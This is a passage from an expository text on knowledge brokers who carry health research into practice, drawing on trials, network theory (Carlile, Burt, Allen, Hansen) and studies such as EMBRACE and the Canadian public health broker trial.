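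The broker's last task is to hand the work over to staff. Some brokers in the review pressed for protected staff time for finding and using research, and for managers to include the use of evidence in performance appraisals. A simple way to test whether staff are ready is to see if they can do the next search and appraise the results while the broker only watches. If they still need her for every question, the work will probably stop when her contract ends. An organisation may reasonably prefer to keep a permanent broker instead of training everyone, but then it has to budget for one. Handing over also obscures what the broker achieved. Some brokers credited results to the teams they had helped instead of to themselves, which may be fair but makes brokers hard to evaluate.

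### How far one broker's time goes

The Canadian broker worked full time for 30 departments. She contacted each at least once a month, offered each a site visit of one to two days, and held three one-day regional workshops. According to her journal, she spent 80% of her time preparing for and working directly with participants, and 20% on building skills through workshops, webinars and similar sessions.

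Assuming a working year of 1,700 hours, each department received about 57 hours of the broker's time, or a little over an hour a week. About 45 hours went to preparation and direct contact, and the other 11 or so went to group sessions, which several departments could attend at once. A second broker served six French-speaking departments on one-fifth of a full-time post, which also gave each about 57 hours.

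Forty-five hours a year limits what a broker can do for a department. A site visit takes between 7.5 and 15 hours, not counting travel. Monthly contacts take another 24 if each lasts an hour and needs an hour of preparation. This leaves between 6 and 14 hours for the needs assessment, travel, and any searching or appraisal that the department asks for. The total is enough to get to know one manager, explain existing reviews, comment on a programme plan and look closely at a few papers. The broker would not have time to do a new systematic review, which can take a team many months, to sit in on the series of meetings at which a department sets its budget, or to start again with a new contact whenever a manager left.

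The broker could cover 30 departments only because they all wanted help with the same subject, so she could read a review once and use it 30 times. If each department had chosen a different topic, she would have had to learn 30 bodies of research, and reading alone could have taken most of the 57 hours. A funder deciding how many organisations to give one broker should count the topics as well as the organisations.

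The average also doesn't show how much participation varied. About 30% of participants engaged with the broker little or not at all. If she had spent no time on nine of the 30 departments, the other 21 could have had about 81 hours each. On some site visits she met only her contact, and on others she met a division of more than 100 people.

Preparation took 40% to 50% of the broker's time early in the project but fell to 30% as she and the participants became more skilled. A one-year post therefore ends just as the broker is becoming more productive. Dobbins and colleagues concluded that a broker would probably need several years to change an organisation's capacity to use evidence, and that she should work with several people in each department.

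Later projects have planned for more time per site. *Maximising Embedded Pharmacists in AGed CAre Medication Advisory Committees (MEGA-MAC)* (Cross, Blakeley and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in up to 15 Australian care homes. A pharmacist acts as broker in each home for about four hours a week over nine months, or roughly 156 hours. A second broker, from the committee that oversees the home's use of medicines, adds about an hour a week. Each home is due to get more than three times as many hours as a Canadian department did, in a shorter period.

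### Matching the method to what separates the two sides

More hours won't help if the broker spends them on the wrong task. Sending a clearer summary makes sense for a manager who could not follow the first one, but not for a manager who understood it and would lose half her staff by acting on it. Carlile (2004) distinguishes three kinds of boundary between groups with different specialist knowledge, each harder to cross than the last.

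At a **syntactic** boundary, a common language is enough for the groups to tell each other what they need. Carlile's examples are a price and a technical specification. While conditions stay stable, one group can transfer what it knows to the other. At a **semantic** boundary, something new has made the common language unreliable. Both groups still say "price" or "specification", but they have to translate their knowledge by working out what the word now means to each of them. At a **pragmatic** boundary, the groups also have conflicting interests. They have to negotiate trade-offs and change some of what they know and do, which Carlile calls transforming knowledge.

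A care home that wants to reduce its use of antipsychotic drugs might meet all three:

| What separates the two sides | What the broker does | Care home example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (syntactic) | Transfers the document, with a glossary if necessary | The guideline uses generic drug names and the home's charts use brand names, so the broker adds a list of equivalents |
| Meaning (semantic) | Translates, and checks that both sides now mean the same thing | The guideline accepts the drugs for aggression that threatens someone; night staff include shouting in this and the doctor does not, so the broker has them go through past cases together |
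| Interests (pragmatic) | Helps the two sides negotiate a new way of working | Staff fear that lower doses will leave them with more distressed residents and no extra help, so they agree with managers and doctors on slower reductions and more staff on nights |

In the third row, the care home's staff and managers can negotiate how quickly to reduce doses, who watches the residents, and what counts as doing the job well, but they can't negotiate facts such as whether antipsychotics raise the risk of stroke. Staff may also know things that the guideline's developers did not, such as which residents become distressed at particular times of day, and the eventual protocol should take account of this knowledge.

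The boundaries are nested, so people negotiating still need a common vocabulary and common meanings. Some conflicts appear only after translation has succeeded. Until then, night staff may agree to "appropriate use" of antipsychotics because they believe they already practise it. A broker can get some idea of which boundary she faces by asking people to explain a recommendation in their own words and say what it would change for them. If they explain it correctly and still object, a clearer leaflet is unlikely to help. Carlile argues that organisations get into trouble when they treat a pragmatic boundary as a matter of transfer.

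The idea grew out of fieldwork in manufacturing. Carlile's *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002) used ethnography, the close observation of people at work, to study four functions in the development and production of a high-volume product. The functions depended on one another, but each organised its knowledge differently. Carlile describes this knowledge as localised, embedded and invested, meaning that people know most about the problems their own function faces, much of what they know is part of how they work, and they have put effort into acquiring it. Changing a design can therefore make some of a colleague's hard-won expertise worthless, even if everyone understands why the change is necessary. A second study, *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004), set out the three boundaries and illustrated them with a shared engineering tool that staff used early in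 vehicle design.

Carlile's account of the jet engine market shows what transforming knowledge can involve. In the early 1990s General Electric began to sell passenger jet engines at cost and earn its money from servicing them. To profit from this, it needed engines that were easy to service, so it brought maintenance staff into discussions with design engineers and let the maintenance staff press for changes. This altered what counted as a good design and who could question one. Pratt & Whitney, the previous market leader, bought service companies but did not change its engines or organisation in the same way. It made money servicing General Electric's engines and usually lost money servicing its own. However, Carlile is explaining a commercial success in hindsight, and the two companies may have differed in other important ways.

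There is suggestive evidence that the three boundaries apply to health care. For *Knowledge boundaries for implementation of quality improvement interventions* (2024), Lyng, Strømme and colleagues interviewed managers and development nurses during two improvement projects in Norwegian nursing homes and home care services. Some problems concerned transfer. One organisation sent one or two employees on a course but could not find a way to pass on what they had learned. Others concerned meaning. One nurse was in charge of simulation training without knowing exactly what it involved. Resistance, workload and a lack of ownership belonged to the pragmatic boundary. Lyng and colleagues noticed the resemblance to Carlile's scheme after coding the interviews, and then sorted the problems to fit it. They left out a few, such as disrespectful behaviour and having too many people involved. The study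 shows that the scheme is convenient for sorting problems, but it does not show that brokers who use it do better.

When designers and production staff in one firm can't agree, a manager can decide for them, but a university researcher and a hospital ward have no manager in common. A broker between them has to rely on voluntary agreement. *Translating evidence-based knowledge objects into practice* applies Carlile's ideas to health care and proposes that the more groups evidence passes through, the more translation and negotiation it needs, and the more likely its content is to change.

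### Letting a shared object do some of the work

A broker with an hour a week for each organisation can't be present at every conversation, but a well-chosen form or checklist can sometimes take her place. The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in 1989 for something that several groups use for their own purposes but that remains recognisable to all of them. They had studied a zoology museum in California that relied on amateur collectors and trappers as well as scientists. The collectors recorded, in a standard way, where and when they had caught each animal. The scientists could use these records whether or not the collectors shared their theories.

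Star and Griesemer described four types of boundary object: repositories, ideal types, maps and standardised forms. A library is a repository, and a simplified diagram that fits no particular case exactly is an ideal type. Health care has many standardised forms. *The Liverpool Care Pathway for the Dying Patient*, a study of a care plan that England adopted and later abandoned, cites the view that care pathways are classic boundary objects because clinicians, managers and patients all have an interest in them. It also notes that boundary objects can block change as well as help it.

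The EMBRACE trial in Australian care homes uses a checklist in this way. *Evidence-based Medication knowledge Brokers in Residential Aged CarE (EMBRACE)* (Bell, La Caze and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for the trial, in which pharmacists act as brokers for a new national guideline on psychotropic drugs. The trial team converted the guideline into indicators, nine of them for antipsychotics. These include whether the home has a record of informed consent, whether there is a date for the next review, and whether, after 12 weeks, the doctor is reducing the dose or has a documented second opinion for continuing. Trained nurses or other health professionals collect the data every three months. A dashboard then shows each home its results beside those of its parent organisation and of all the homes in the trial.

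A nurse can use an indicator as a task, a manager can use the same indicator as a percentage, and the guideline's developers can use it as a recommendation. None of them has to adopt another's point of view. The pharmacist can then spend meetings on why a home is doing badly on consent, rather than on establishing that it is. But most of the indicators measure what staff have written down. A home could record a plan for managing distress without drugs and never carry it out, so the broker still needs to talk to staff and see what they do.

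Shared documents can also hide disagreement, because two groups can sign the same form but understand it differently. *Organizational mechanisms in digital public health transformation*, a 2026 paper, argues that objects such as data dictionaries and case definitions are valuable only if they lead people to disclose their assumptions, find incompatible definitions and record trade-offs. Groups can easily check whether they understand a form the same way by filling it in together for a few real cases before it becomes official.

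A test suite can do similar work in software, because engineers can run it and see what fails without first reading the research behind it. An AI safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks, with a scoring method, that measures how a model behaves in risky situations. Researchers could in principle use one to pass their concerns to a company in a form its engineers can act on. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of such benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those in industry used internal methods rather than published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. These methods included user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The developers often did not know whether anyone was using their published benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether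 other companies or research groups had adopted it.

Five interviews can't show how common this is, but they show how a shared object can fail at each of Carlile's boundaries. Publishing the benchmark is a transfer, and without feedback its developers can't tell whether even the transfer has worked. The two sides may also disagree about meaning. One interviewee, who worked on mental health, found that even clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Developers have to settle such disagreements to write a scoring rule, and a company that would have settled them differently may consider the score irrelevant. Interests can differ too. One developer regarded holding companies to account as a good use for benchmarks, but a company may have little interest in a test that mainly does that. A broker could help by bringing the two sides together before the developers finalize the scoring,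 and by asking the company later whether it ran the test and what it did about the result.

### Skills and training

Dobbins and colleagues wanted a broker with a master's degree in science, extensive knowledge of Canadian public health, and experience of research, healthy-weight programmes and public health decision-making. They also thought a broker should be a diplomatic mediator who could communicate well and motivate people. Few people have all of this, and Dobbins and colleagues did not know how far training could supply what was missing. Reading and appraising studies can be taught, and the broker's own work with health departments depended on this. It is less clear that a course can teach someone to win the trust of an unresponsive manager.

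One solution is to narrow the job. EMBRACE asks its brokers to help with one guideline, whose developers have already searched the literature and resolved conflicts between studies. Applicants must be registered pharmacists who are available for 12 months and can complete the care provider's induction. Experience in aged care is desirable but not essential. Pharmacists already know about the drugs, and often know the doctors and nurses. In *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives of pharmacist roles in residential aged care*, a 2026 review of qualitative studies, colleagues described pharmacists in care homes as knowledge brokers who helped others communicate, and most valued those who supported the way the team already worked together.

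The EMBRACE pharmacists train for 16.5 hours over four to five weeks before the trial starts. Nine of those hours are a general course for pharmacists in aged care. Three workshops, totalling 4.5 hours, cover putting evidence into practice, working with the people concerned and managing change. The other three hours are split equally between the guideline and the design of the trial. This seems reasonable preparation for helping a home follow a guideline that others have written, but it would be little preparation for the Canadian broker's job, in which participants could send in any article and ask whether to believe it.

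In the homes, the pharmacists combine the broker's three roles. They fit the guideline into local policies and assess barriers to its use. They train staff, audit care and report the results. They also connect doctors, nurses, residents and families with one another. The pharmacist draws up an action plan for each home with its medication committee and revises it every quarter. ANZCTR's *Evidence-based Medication knowledge Brokers in Residential Aged CarE (EMBRACE)* (2023), the trial's registry entry, lists the brokers as working one to four days a week, depending on how many homes they cover.

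Another solution is to split the job between two people, as Cross and colleagues do. Their pharmacist leads the work and supplies the knowledge of medicines. The partner, preferably not a pharmacist, already sits on the medication committee and knows how the home makes decisions. The training is online, takes about four hours, and is compulsory only for the pharmacist. Pairing makes it easier to cover the necessary skills, and the home keeps some of the knowledge if one person leaves. The drawback is that two busy people have to find time for each other as well as for everyone else.

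However an employer divides the work, brokers will meet problems that no course has covered. The EMBRACE pharmacists have a discussion board and monthly meetings with the trial team. The team uses these to check that the pharmacists are delivering the service as planned, but a pharmacist whose action plan has stalled can also use them to ask how others have dealt with the same problem.

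## Where to place the go-between

The pharmacists in the EMBRACE trial work inside the care homes that the guideline is for, while the Canadian broker visited health departments from outside. Someone setting up a go-between's post can put it in the organisation that might use the research, in the group that produces it, in both through a joint appointment, or in a third body that serves them.

| Where the post is | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | Example |
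|---|---|---|---|
| User organisation | The broker hears about decisions early, knows who makes them and can see whether anyone acts | The broker may lose touch with research, and managers may fill the post with other work | A pharmacist who helps a care home follow a guideline |
| Research group | The broker knows the weak points of the evidence and can question the people who produced it | The broker may push the group's own findings and learn too late what practitioners need | A university researcher who presents the team's trials to hospitals |
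| Third body | The broker can serve many organisations and has no findings of her own to promote | The broker has no authority on either side and few daily contacts there | A broker in a regional network for the care of older people |
| Both | The broker has colleagues on each side and a reason to be in both buildings | The broker answers to two managers, who may want different things | A researcher who spends part of the week in a hospital |

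Few studies compare these placements directly. But research that began in industrial laboratories in the 1960s has examined how outside knowledge gets into organisations and who is well placed to bring it in.

### Gatekeepers in industrial laboratories

Companies wanted to know how their engineers learned about technology developed elsewhere. Allen and Cohen (1969), in *Information Flow in Research and Development Laboratories*, mapped who talked to whom about technical matters in two laboratories. A few people supplied many of their colleagues with information, and they either had more contacts outside the organisation than other staff or read more of the literature. Outside knowledge often reached these people first and then everyone else through them. Allen (1984), in *Managing the Flow of Technology*, called them gatekeepers.

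In later comparisons across more laboratories, reported in course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the staff who communicated most read significantly more refereed journals than their colleagues in nine out of ten laboratories. They also had significantly more outside contacts in all seven laboratories with figures on these. The slides describe gatekeepers as the best technical performers in the organisation, usually first-level supervisors or below. They also say that gatekeepers are easy to find because everyone knows who they are, but that management cannot create them.

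None of this shows that gatekeepers improve a project's performance. Katz and Tushman (1979) tested that in *External Communication and Project Performance*, and expected the answer to depend on the type of work. A team that develops a company's products builds up its own shorthand and assumptions about what counts as a solution. These make conversation within the team efficient but make outsiders hard to understand, so the team needs someone who can translate. Scientists doing basic research share methods and vocabulary with scientists elsewhere, so they can talk to them directly.

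Katz and Tushman studied the research and development site of a large American corporation, where 345 professionals worked on 61 projects. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, staff listed everyone they had talked to about work, inside or outside the company. Katz and Tushman counted people as gatekeepers if they ranked in the top fifth both for conversations within their department and for conversations outside the company. Seven department managers and two laboratory directors separately used a seven-point scale to rate the technical performance of the projects they knew.

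Overall, gatekeepers seemed to make little difference. The 20 projects that had one scored 4.70 on average, and the 40 without scored 4.53. The picture changed when Katz and Tushman separated the projects by type:

| Type of project | With a gatekeeper | Without | Correlation between having a gatekeeper and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, such as new work in glass physics | 5 | 9 | −0.47 |
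| Development of new products or processes | 8 | 15 | +0.51 |
| Technical service, such as cutting the cost of an existing product | 7 | 16 | No significant difference |

In research projects, direct contact between all members and outsiders worked better than relying on a gatekeeper. Managers rated these projects higher the more their members talked to outsiders, whether or not there was a gatekeeper. In development projects, more outside conversation went with worse performance if there was no gatekeeper (a correlation of −0.45) but with better performance if there was one, even after Katz and Tushman left out the gatekeeper's own conversations. They inferred that gatekeepers had taught their colleagues how to deal with outsiders, much as knowledge brokers do when they build capacity. For technical service projects, they suggested that senior managers could provide the link to outsiders,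 because the technology was mature and much of the expertise lay higher up the hierarchy.

The sample is small, with only five research projects that had gatekeepers, and it comes from one company. If gatekeepers are the best engineers there, development projects with gatekeepers may have done well partly because they had a very good engineer, but that wouldn't explain why research projects with gatekeepers did worse. The 1980 journal version of *External Communication and Project Performance* draws the same distinction between research and development projects.

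By analogy, a go-between should be most useful where practitioners' work is full of local terms and routines, as in a care home or a home nursing service. A hospital cardiologist who reads the same journals and attends the same conferences as the researchers can call them directly, and a broker would probably slow both sides down.

### Ties on both sides

Being employed by the user organisation doesn't make someone a gatekeeper. Tushman and Scanlan (1981), in *Characteristics and External Orientations of Boundary Spanning Individuals*, found that the characteristics of people who span boundaries depended on their unit's work and on which boundary they spanned. In a second paper that year, they reported that only people with strong ties both inside and outside the organisation brought outside information into it. Katz and Tushman cite earlier studies in which people with many outside contacts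 were often isolated from their own colleagues and often performed poorly. A hospital that hires a researcher with excellent outside contacts as its broker may therefore find that nobody on the wards consults that person.

Rank does not substitute for these ties. In the development and technical service projects, supervisors' outside conversations were correlated with better project performance when the supervisors were also gatekeepers, and with worse performance when they were not. An employer choosing a broker from existing staff might do better to ask staff whom they consult on technical questions than to pick a department head.

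By the early 1990s some companies were formally appointing gatekeepers instead of waiting for them to emerge. Nochur and Allen (1992), in *Do nominated boundary spanners become effective technological gatekeepers?*, followed appointees in a major company's operating units who were responsible for bringing in technology from its central research laboratory. The appointees had more contact with the laboratory than their colleagues did and were more likely to adopt its technologies themselves. But they were not effective in passing those technologies on to other technical staff, so the appointment had apparently not given them a gatekeeper's position among their colleagues.

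This suggests appointing people colleagues already turn to, or giving a newcomer plenty of time to become such a person, because a job title alone may not solve the problem. The evidence comes from one company, though, and the appointees were technical staff rather than trained brokers.

Outside contacts need time as well. In a study of experts at IBM, described in ESMT Berlin's *A study shows how to find new ideas inside and outside*, people with broad external networks were more innovative than people with narrow ones only when they gave those contacts enough time and attention. The most common source of new ideas was colleagues inside the firm. Tartari, Ter Wal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that many people with contacts in both industry and universities don't use the opportunities this gives them. So a long list of contacts is a weak qualification for the post, and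 a joint appointment can fail just because one side gets only the hours left over from the other.

### Five positions between two groups

"Inside" and "outside" are rather coarse descriptions because they leave out who is passing what to whom. Gould and Fernandez (1989) worked out a finer scheme in *Structures of Mediation*. They divided the people in a network into non-overlapping groups and considered every case in which one person passes something to another through a third. These cases fall into five types, depending on which of the three people share a group. The examples below treat researchers as one group and practitioners as another.

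| Position | Who belongs to which group | Research-to-practice example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All three belong to the same group | A nurse shows a new colleague how another nurse on the team does the ankle test |
| Gatekeeper | The broker and the recipient share a group; the source is outside it | A hospital pharmacist hears about a trial from a university team and explains it to the ward's doctors |
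| Representative | The source and the broker share a group; the recipient is outside it | A member of a research team presents her colleagues' results to a health department |
| Itinerant broker | The source and the recipient share a group; the broker is outside it | A visiting researcher tells one care home how another has reduced its use of antipsychotics |
| Liaison | All three belong to different groups | A charity's broker takes a university's findings to a home nursing agency |

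Terms vary here too. LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, part of a textbook on network methods, calls the itinerant broker a consultant. The groups can also be smaller than a whole organisation. *Information seeking for making evidence-informed decisions* applied the scheme to staff within one Canadian public health department.

Three of the placements each correspond roughly to one position. A broker in the user organisation is mainly a gatekeeper, one in the research group is mainly a representative, and one in a third body is a liaison. But one person can hold several positions in a week. The Canadian broker was a liaison when she took a university's review to a health department, and an itinerant broker when she told one department what another had tried. A pharmacist in a care home becomes a representative when she tells the guideline's developers that a recommendation doesn't work on night shifts.

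An employer can use the scheme to check a job description for gaps. If the employer wants practitioners' problems to influence what researchers study, a gatekeeper who only brings findings in is not enough. Someone also has to take questions out to the researchers, who need a reason to listen. The scheme fits joint appointments badly because it puts each person in only one group. People at the university may see a researcher with a hospital post as a gatekeeper, while ward staff see her as a representative. Which role she has in practice depends on whether the ward staff regard her as one of them.

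### What a gap is worth to the person who bridges it

People mostly talk to others in their own group, so information and habits differ more between groups than within them. The sociologist Ronald Burt calls the gaps between groups structural holes. Someone with contacts on both sides learns things from each that the other hasn't heard. *Social Origins of Good Ideas* (Burt, 2003) describes four ways to use this position, each more demanding than the one before. A broker can make each side aware of the other's interests and difficulties, carry a good practice across, see an analogy between groups that seem to have nothing in common, or combine elements from both into something new.

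In research and practice, the first might mean telling a trial team that nurses have ten minutes per visit. The second might mean bringing one clinic's bandaging protocol to another. A broker who noticed that an airline's checklist could help an operating theatre would be using an analogy. Designing a trial around the way nurses already schedule their visits would be a synthesis.

Burt also devised a measure, called constraint, of how far a person's contacts lead back to one another. Low constraint means many separate sources, and high constraint means that the contacts mostly know each other and could manage without the person in the middle. For a person i, the formula is:

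constraint = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here p_ij is the share of i's contact time that goes to contact j. The inner sum adds the indirect routes to j through every other contact q, each calculated by multiplying the share of i's time that goes to q by the share of q's time that goes to j. Squaring gives extra weight to a contact who takes up much of i's network, directly or through others. The outer sum adds the results for all of i's contacts.

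Suppose a broker divides her time equally among four people, so that each gets 0.25 of it, and each of them divides their own time equally among everyone they know in this small network, including her.

| The four contacts | Calculation for each contact | Constraint (four times that) |
|---|---|---|
| None know each other | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Two pairs know each other | (0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5)² = 0.1406 | 0.56 |
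| All know each other | (0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.25)² = 0.1914 | 0.77 |

In the second row, each contact splits their time equally between the broker and one other person, which gives the 0.5. In the third row, each contact knows four people, so there are three indirect routes to every contact, each worth 0.25 × 0.25.

If the four contacts are two researchers and two nursing managers, a broker who introduces them all to one another raises her own constraint from 0.25 to 0.77. She has done her job well, but she has lost the position that made her useful, because a researcher who wants to know how many nurses can do the ankle test now asks a manager directly.

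She can recover her position by finding new contacts. If she adds four who don't know each other or the first four, and divides her time equally among all eight, her constraint falls back to about 0.25, but each original contact gets half as much of her time as before. This is one argument for a third body, which can move a broker to new gaps as old ones close. A broker employed by a single hospital has fewer places to go and may have an incentive, perhaps without noticing it, to remain necessary.

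Constraint measures an opportunity for the broker, so a funder would be unwise to judge brokers by whether they keep it low. A rise may be good for the organisations. It can also be a bad sign, for example if the broker has stopped talking to anyone outside a small circle of friends who already knew each other.

### Good ideas at the edges of groups

Burt tested the value of such positions among managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He asked them whom they discussed their work with and asked for their ideas on improving the supply chain, which senior managers then rated. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, the version he published in 2004, gives the study population as 673 managers. Managers whose discussion networks spanned more structural holes were more likely to express an idea, and senior managers rated their ideas higher and were less likely to dismiss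 them. These managers also tended to have higher pay, better performance evaluations and more promotions.

Burt describes this as creativity through "an import-export business", since an idea that is ordinary in one group may be valuable in another. This is encouraging for a knowledge broker, who need not be the cleverest person on either side. But it is hard to tell cause from effect in the study, because able managers may attract varied contacts, and promotion brings people into contact with other departments. Burt himself says networks do not act and only provide a context in which people can.

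What happened to the ideas afterwards matters more for uptake. Managers had good ideas because they knew people in separate groups, but they mostly discussed those ideas with colleagues in ways that left the groups as separate as before. An idea about coordinating two divisions could therefore circulate among people in one division who already agreed with it. Similarly, a broker in a research group could have an excellent idea for a hospital but try it out on other researchers.

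### Keeping people apart or joining them

Going by the calculation with four contacts, it might seem sensible for a broker never to introduce anyone. Some brokers do keep their contacts apart, and profit from it. The sociologist Georg Simmel called this person the *tertius gaudens*, the third who benefits, as when a buyer plays two sellers off against each other. Burt took up the idea in his early work on structural holes.

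David Obstfeld (2005) contrasted this figure with the *tertius iungens*, the third who joins, who introduces strangers or helps acquaintances work together. In *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation*, Obstfeld studied an engineering division of a car manufacturer through interviews, observation and a survey. People inclined to connect others were more involved in innovation. So were people in dense networks, where most contacts know one another, and this second finding seems to contradict Burt.

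The two findings are easier to reconcile if having an idea and carrying it out are different tasks. Someone with contacts in separate groups hears more new information. Putting a new part into a car requires designers, production engineers and buyers to cooperate, which is easier if they already know each other or somebody brings them together. Obstfeld measured involvement in innovation and Burt measured the quality of ideas, so both may be right about different stages. Neither study randomly assigned people to networks, and people in engineering projects get to know other engineers through their work.

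For knowledge translation, the joiner is the better model, because the aim is for research to be used, no matter who gets the credit. But a broker can reasonably carry some messages herself at first, and introduce people once they have a question they can work on together. For example, a manager may tell a broker in confidence that her department cannot do what a guideline requires, but not say so in front of the guideline's developers. Employers can help by rewarding brokers for introductions after which people work together without them, rather than for the number of requests they handle.

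*Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a 2013 systematic review by Long, Cunningham and Braithwaite, supports a similar balance. It covered 24 empirical studies from 1994 to 2011, from health care and many other settings. Brokers could bring good ideas to isolated groups and increase cooperation between them. But a densely connected network spreads information more efficiently than a sparse one that relies on a few bridges, and brokers who hold specialised knowledge that everyone needs can become overwhelmed. The studies identified brokers in very different ways, so it is hard to say how large these effects are. The studies give little reason to keep two groups dependent on one person once direct contact is practical.

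### Finding knowledge and transferring it

The right placement also depends on how complex the knowledge is. In *The Search-Transfer Problem*, Morten Hansen (1999) studied 120 product development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. Weak ties between divisions, meaning distant and infrequent contact, helped teams find useful knowledge in other divisions. Projects with weak ties finished faster when that knowledge was simple, but weak ties slowed them down when it was complex, because people needed a close relationship to transfer it.

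Weak ties help with searching partly because they take little time to maintain. An engineer can keep up with a dozen divisions through occasional calls, but can work closely with only two or three. Complex knowledge is harder to pass on because much of it is unwritten or depends on other parts of the system. The recipient has to ask questions, try something, find that it doesn't work and ask again, so the source has to be willing to keep answering.

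A new maximum dose for a drug is simple knowledge, and a broker in a third organisation can pass it to 30 hospitals in a day. A reorganised leg ulcer service like Ottawa's is complex, because much of what makes it work is not in the written protocol. A broker with an hour a week for each organisation can find such a service and tell the right manager about it, but she probably can't transfer it alone.

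One solution is to separate search from transfer. An outside broker searches widely, finds a match and then arranges for someone who knows the practice well to spend several weeks with the people who want it. Another solution is to put the go-between inside the user organisation and accept that she will know fewer researchers. Hansen's divisions belonged to one company and shared systems and top management, so complex knowledge may be even harder to transfer through weak ties between a university and a hospital.

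### Brokers in a third body

The Seniors Health Research Transfer Network in Ontario, supported by the provincial health ministry, is an example of the third-body option. It began in 2005 and added knowledge brokers in its second year. The brokers helped communities of practice (groups of researchers, caregivers and policy makers with a shared concern) set goals, organise events and find evidence. *Knowledge brokers in a knowledge network* (Conklin, Lusk and colleagues, 2013) draws on evaluations of the network's second to fifth years.

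Members came to value the brokers. In the second year, the brokers helped at least five communities, and three others to a lesser extent, while the data on another three were unclear. The brokers felt they were most successful with new communities. Burt's account would predict this, since people in a new group have not yet met, while members of an established one can already contact each other.

The brokers had influence but no power over the organisations whose staff they helped. The network wrote a formal job description for them in 2006, but years later Conklin and colleagues still called the role "difficult to define, emergent, abstract, episodic, and not fully understood". This may be partly because a network's broker has to find out what would help each group, whereas a hospital's broker can start with the hospital's problems. Conklin and colleagues knew the work closely, because two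 of them had led the evaluation and the other two had been brokers. The evaluation aimed to improve the network, so it gives no firm estimate of how much practice changed.

### Embedded researchers in health services

Joint appointments have become popular in British health services, where they are usually called embedded research. Most commonly, a researcher joins the staff of a hospital or health authority but keeps a university affiliation. A nurse or therapist can also spend time in a research team. In either case, the hope is that people who share an office and meetings will exchange knowledge that would never reach a report. The arrangement builds what Hansen would call strong ties for sharing complex knowledge, and it gives one person ties on both sides of the boundary, as Tushman and Scanlan describe.

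*The effectiveness of knowledge-sharing techniques and approaches in research* (Baxter, Bearne and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that England's National Institute for Health and Care Research had funded. From 9,897 records, the reviewers found 17 studies of researchers sharing knowledge with patients, clinicians, managers or other groups, and kept 15 for the final synthesis. Three of these were about embedded staff.

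In the first, from 2014, nurses went on 14 secondments, lasting 6 to 24 months, to teams tasked with putting research into practice. One nurse brought ideas about nutrition back to her workplace, where an audit later found that referrals to nutrition services had improved and were higher than on comparable wards. This was the only evidence of changed practice in all 15 studies. It counts as uptake, but it comes from one clinical area, and staff on the ward that sent a nurse on secondment may already have been keener on improvement than staff on the other wards.

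The nurse had gone to the research side and come back, and the MIT slides describe a similar pattern among engineers. Those who linked their laboratories to foreign technology tended to have worked abroad and returned home, while visitors from abroad had plenty of foreign contacts but too few local ones. A secondment lets a practitioner make research contacts without having to earn colleagues' trust from scratch, but the employer has to manage without her for up to two years.

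The second study, from 2013, followed 17 allied health professionals, a group that includes physiotherapists and dietitians, who worked as researchers within their clinical teams with support from academic mentors. They became better at research, used what they learned to start changes in practice and tried out findings with patients. But the evaluation, which relied on interviews, reports and the professionals' own reflective diaries, found no impact on their colleagues. Two decades earlier, in a very different setting, Nochur and Allen's appointed gatekeepers also learned from the other side without changing how their colleagues worked.

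The third, from 2019, described three researchers-in-residence, two in hospital trusts and one in an organisation that buys health services for its area. They had to build relationships with staff, keep adjusting the scope of their projects to local needs and maintain their identity as academics. The researchers clearly shared knowledge with their hosts, but nobody formally evaluated the effects.

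One success among three embedded studies, and none among the other twelve, is very weak evidence for embedding, because most of the studies never set out to measure changes in practice. Those that did not include both of the studies of knowledge brokers that Baxter and colleagues included. Settling the matter would take trials that compare embedded brokers with outside ones. Until an employer has such evidence for its own setting, the experience of the allied health professionals suggests the modest precaution of giving the embedded person set hours for working with colleagues, and auditing what those colleagues do as well as what the embedded person learns.

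## What trials show about brokers and uptake

Trials of knowledge brokers usually compare them with cheaper ways of passing on research, such as a website or a series of emails. Brokers have not done well in these comparisons, which are a harder test than asking people whether they found a broker helpful.

### The Canadian trial

The Canadian trial took place when many organisations in the country were creating broker posts on little more than anecdotal evidence. *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange* (Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a broker did more for public health departments than less expensive help. The researchers invited all 141 departments in Canada, and 108 agreed to take part. They grouped these by the size of the population served and randomly assigned 36 to each of three arms.

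All three arms had access to the same seven systematic reviews on promoting healthy body weight in children:

- Departments in the website arm heard by email about health-evidence.ca, where they could find the reviews with quality ratings, short summaries and free full text.
- The messages arm also received seven tailored, targeted messages, one a week at the same time on the same day. Each linked to one review and its summary.
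- The broker arm had the website, the messages and a broker for a year.

Interviewers telephoned one decision-maker in each department, twice in 2004 and once in February 2006, just after the year with the broker ended. For the primary outcome, the decision-maker rated how far the department had considered research evidence in a recent decision about healthy weight, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Because many people in the field distrust such self-ratings, the researchers added a second outcome. They listed 11 kinds of programme or policy that the reviews supported, such as setting goals with individuals or pressing for more physical education classes, and asked which the department was carrying out.

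Eighty-eight departments gave follow-up data, and losses were similar in each arm. The table shows the results, with each arm's average calculated from the differences that Dobbins and colleagues published.

| | Website | Messages | Messages and broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in self-rated use of evidence | +0.74 | +0.32 | +0.65 |
| Programmes before, out of 11 | 6.50 | 5.49 | 6.53 |
| Programmes after | 6.22 | 6.88 | 6.06 |
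| Change in programmes relative to the website arm (95% confidence interval) | | +1.67 (0.37 to 2.97) | −0.19 (−1.50 to 1.12) |

Every arm improved on the self-rating, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Only the messages arm gained on the programme count, yet it had the smallest rise in self-rated use of evidence. Dobbins and colleagues concluded that the rating was probably too vague to be reliable. The count is more concrete and closer to uptake, but it depends on one person's knowledge of what a whole department does, and the existence of a policy doesn't prove that anyone is receiving the service.

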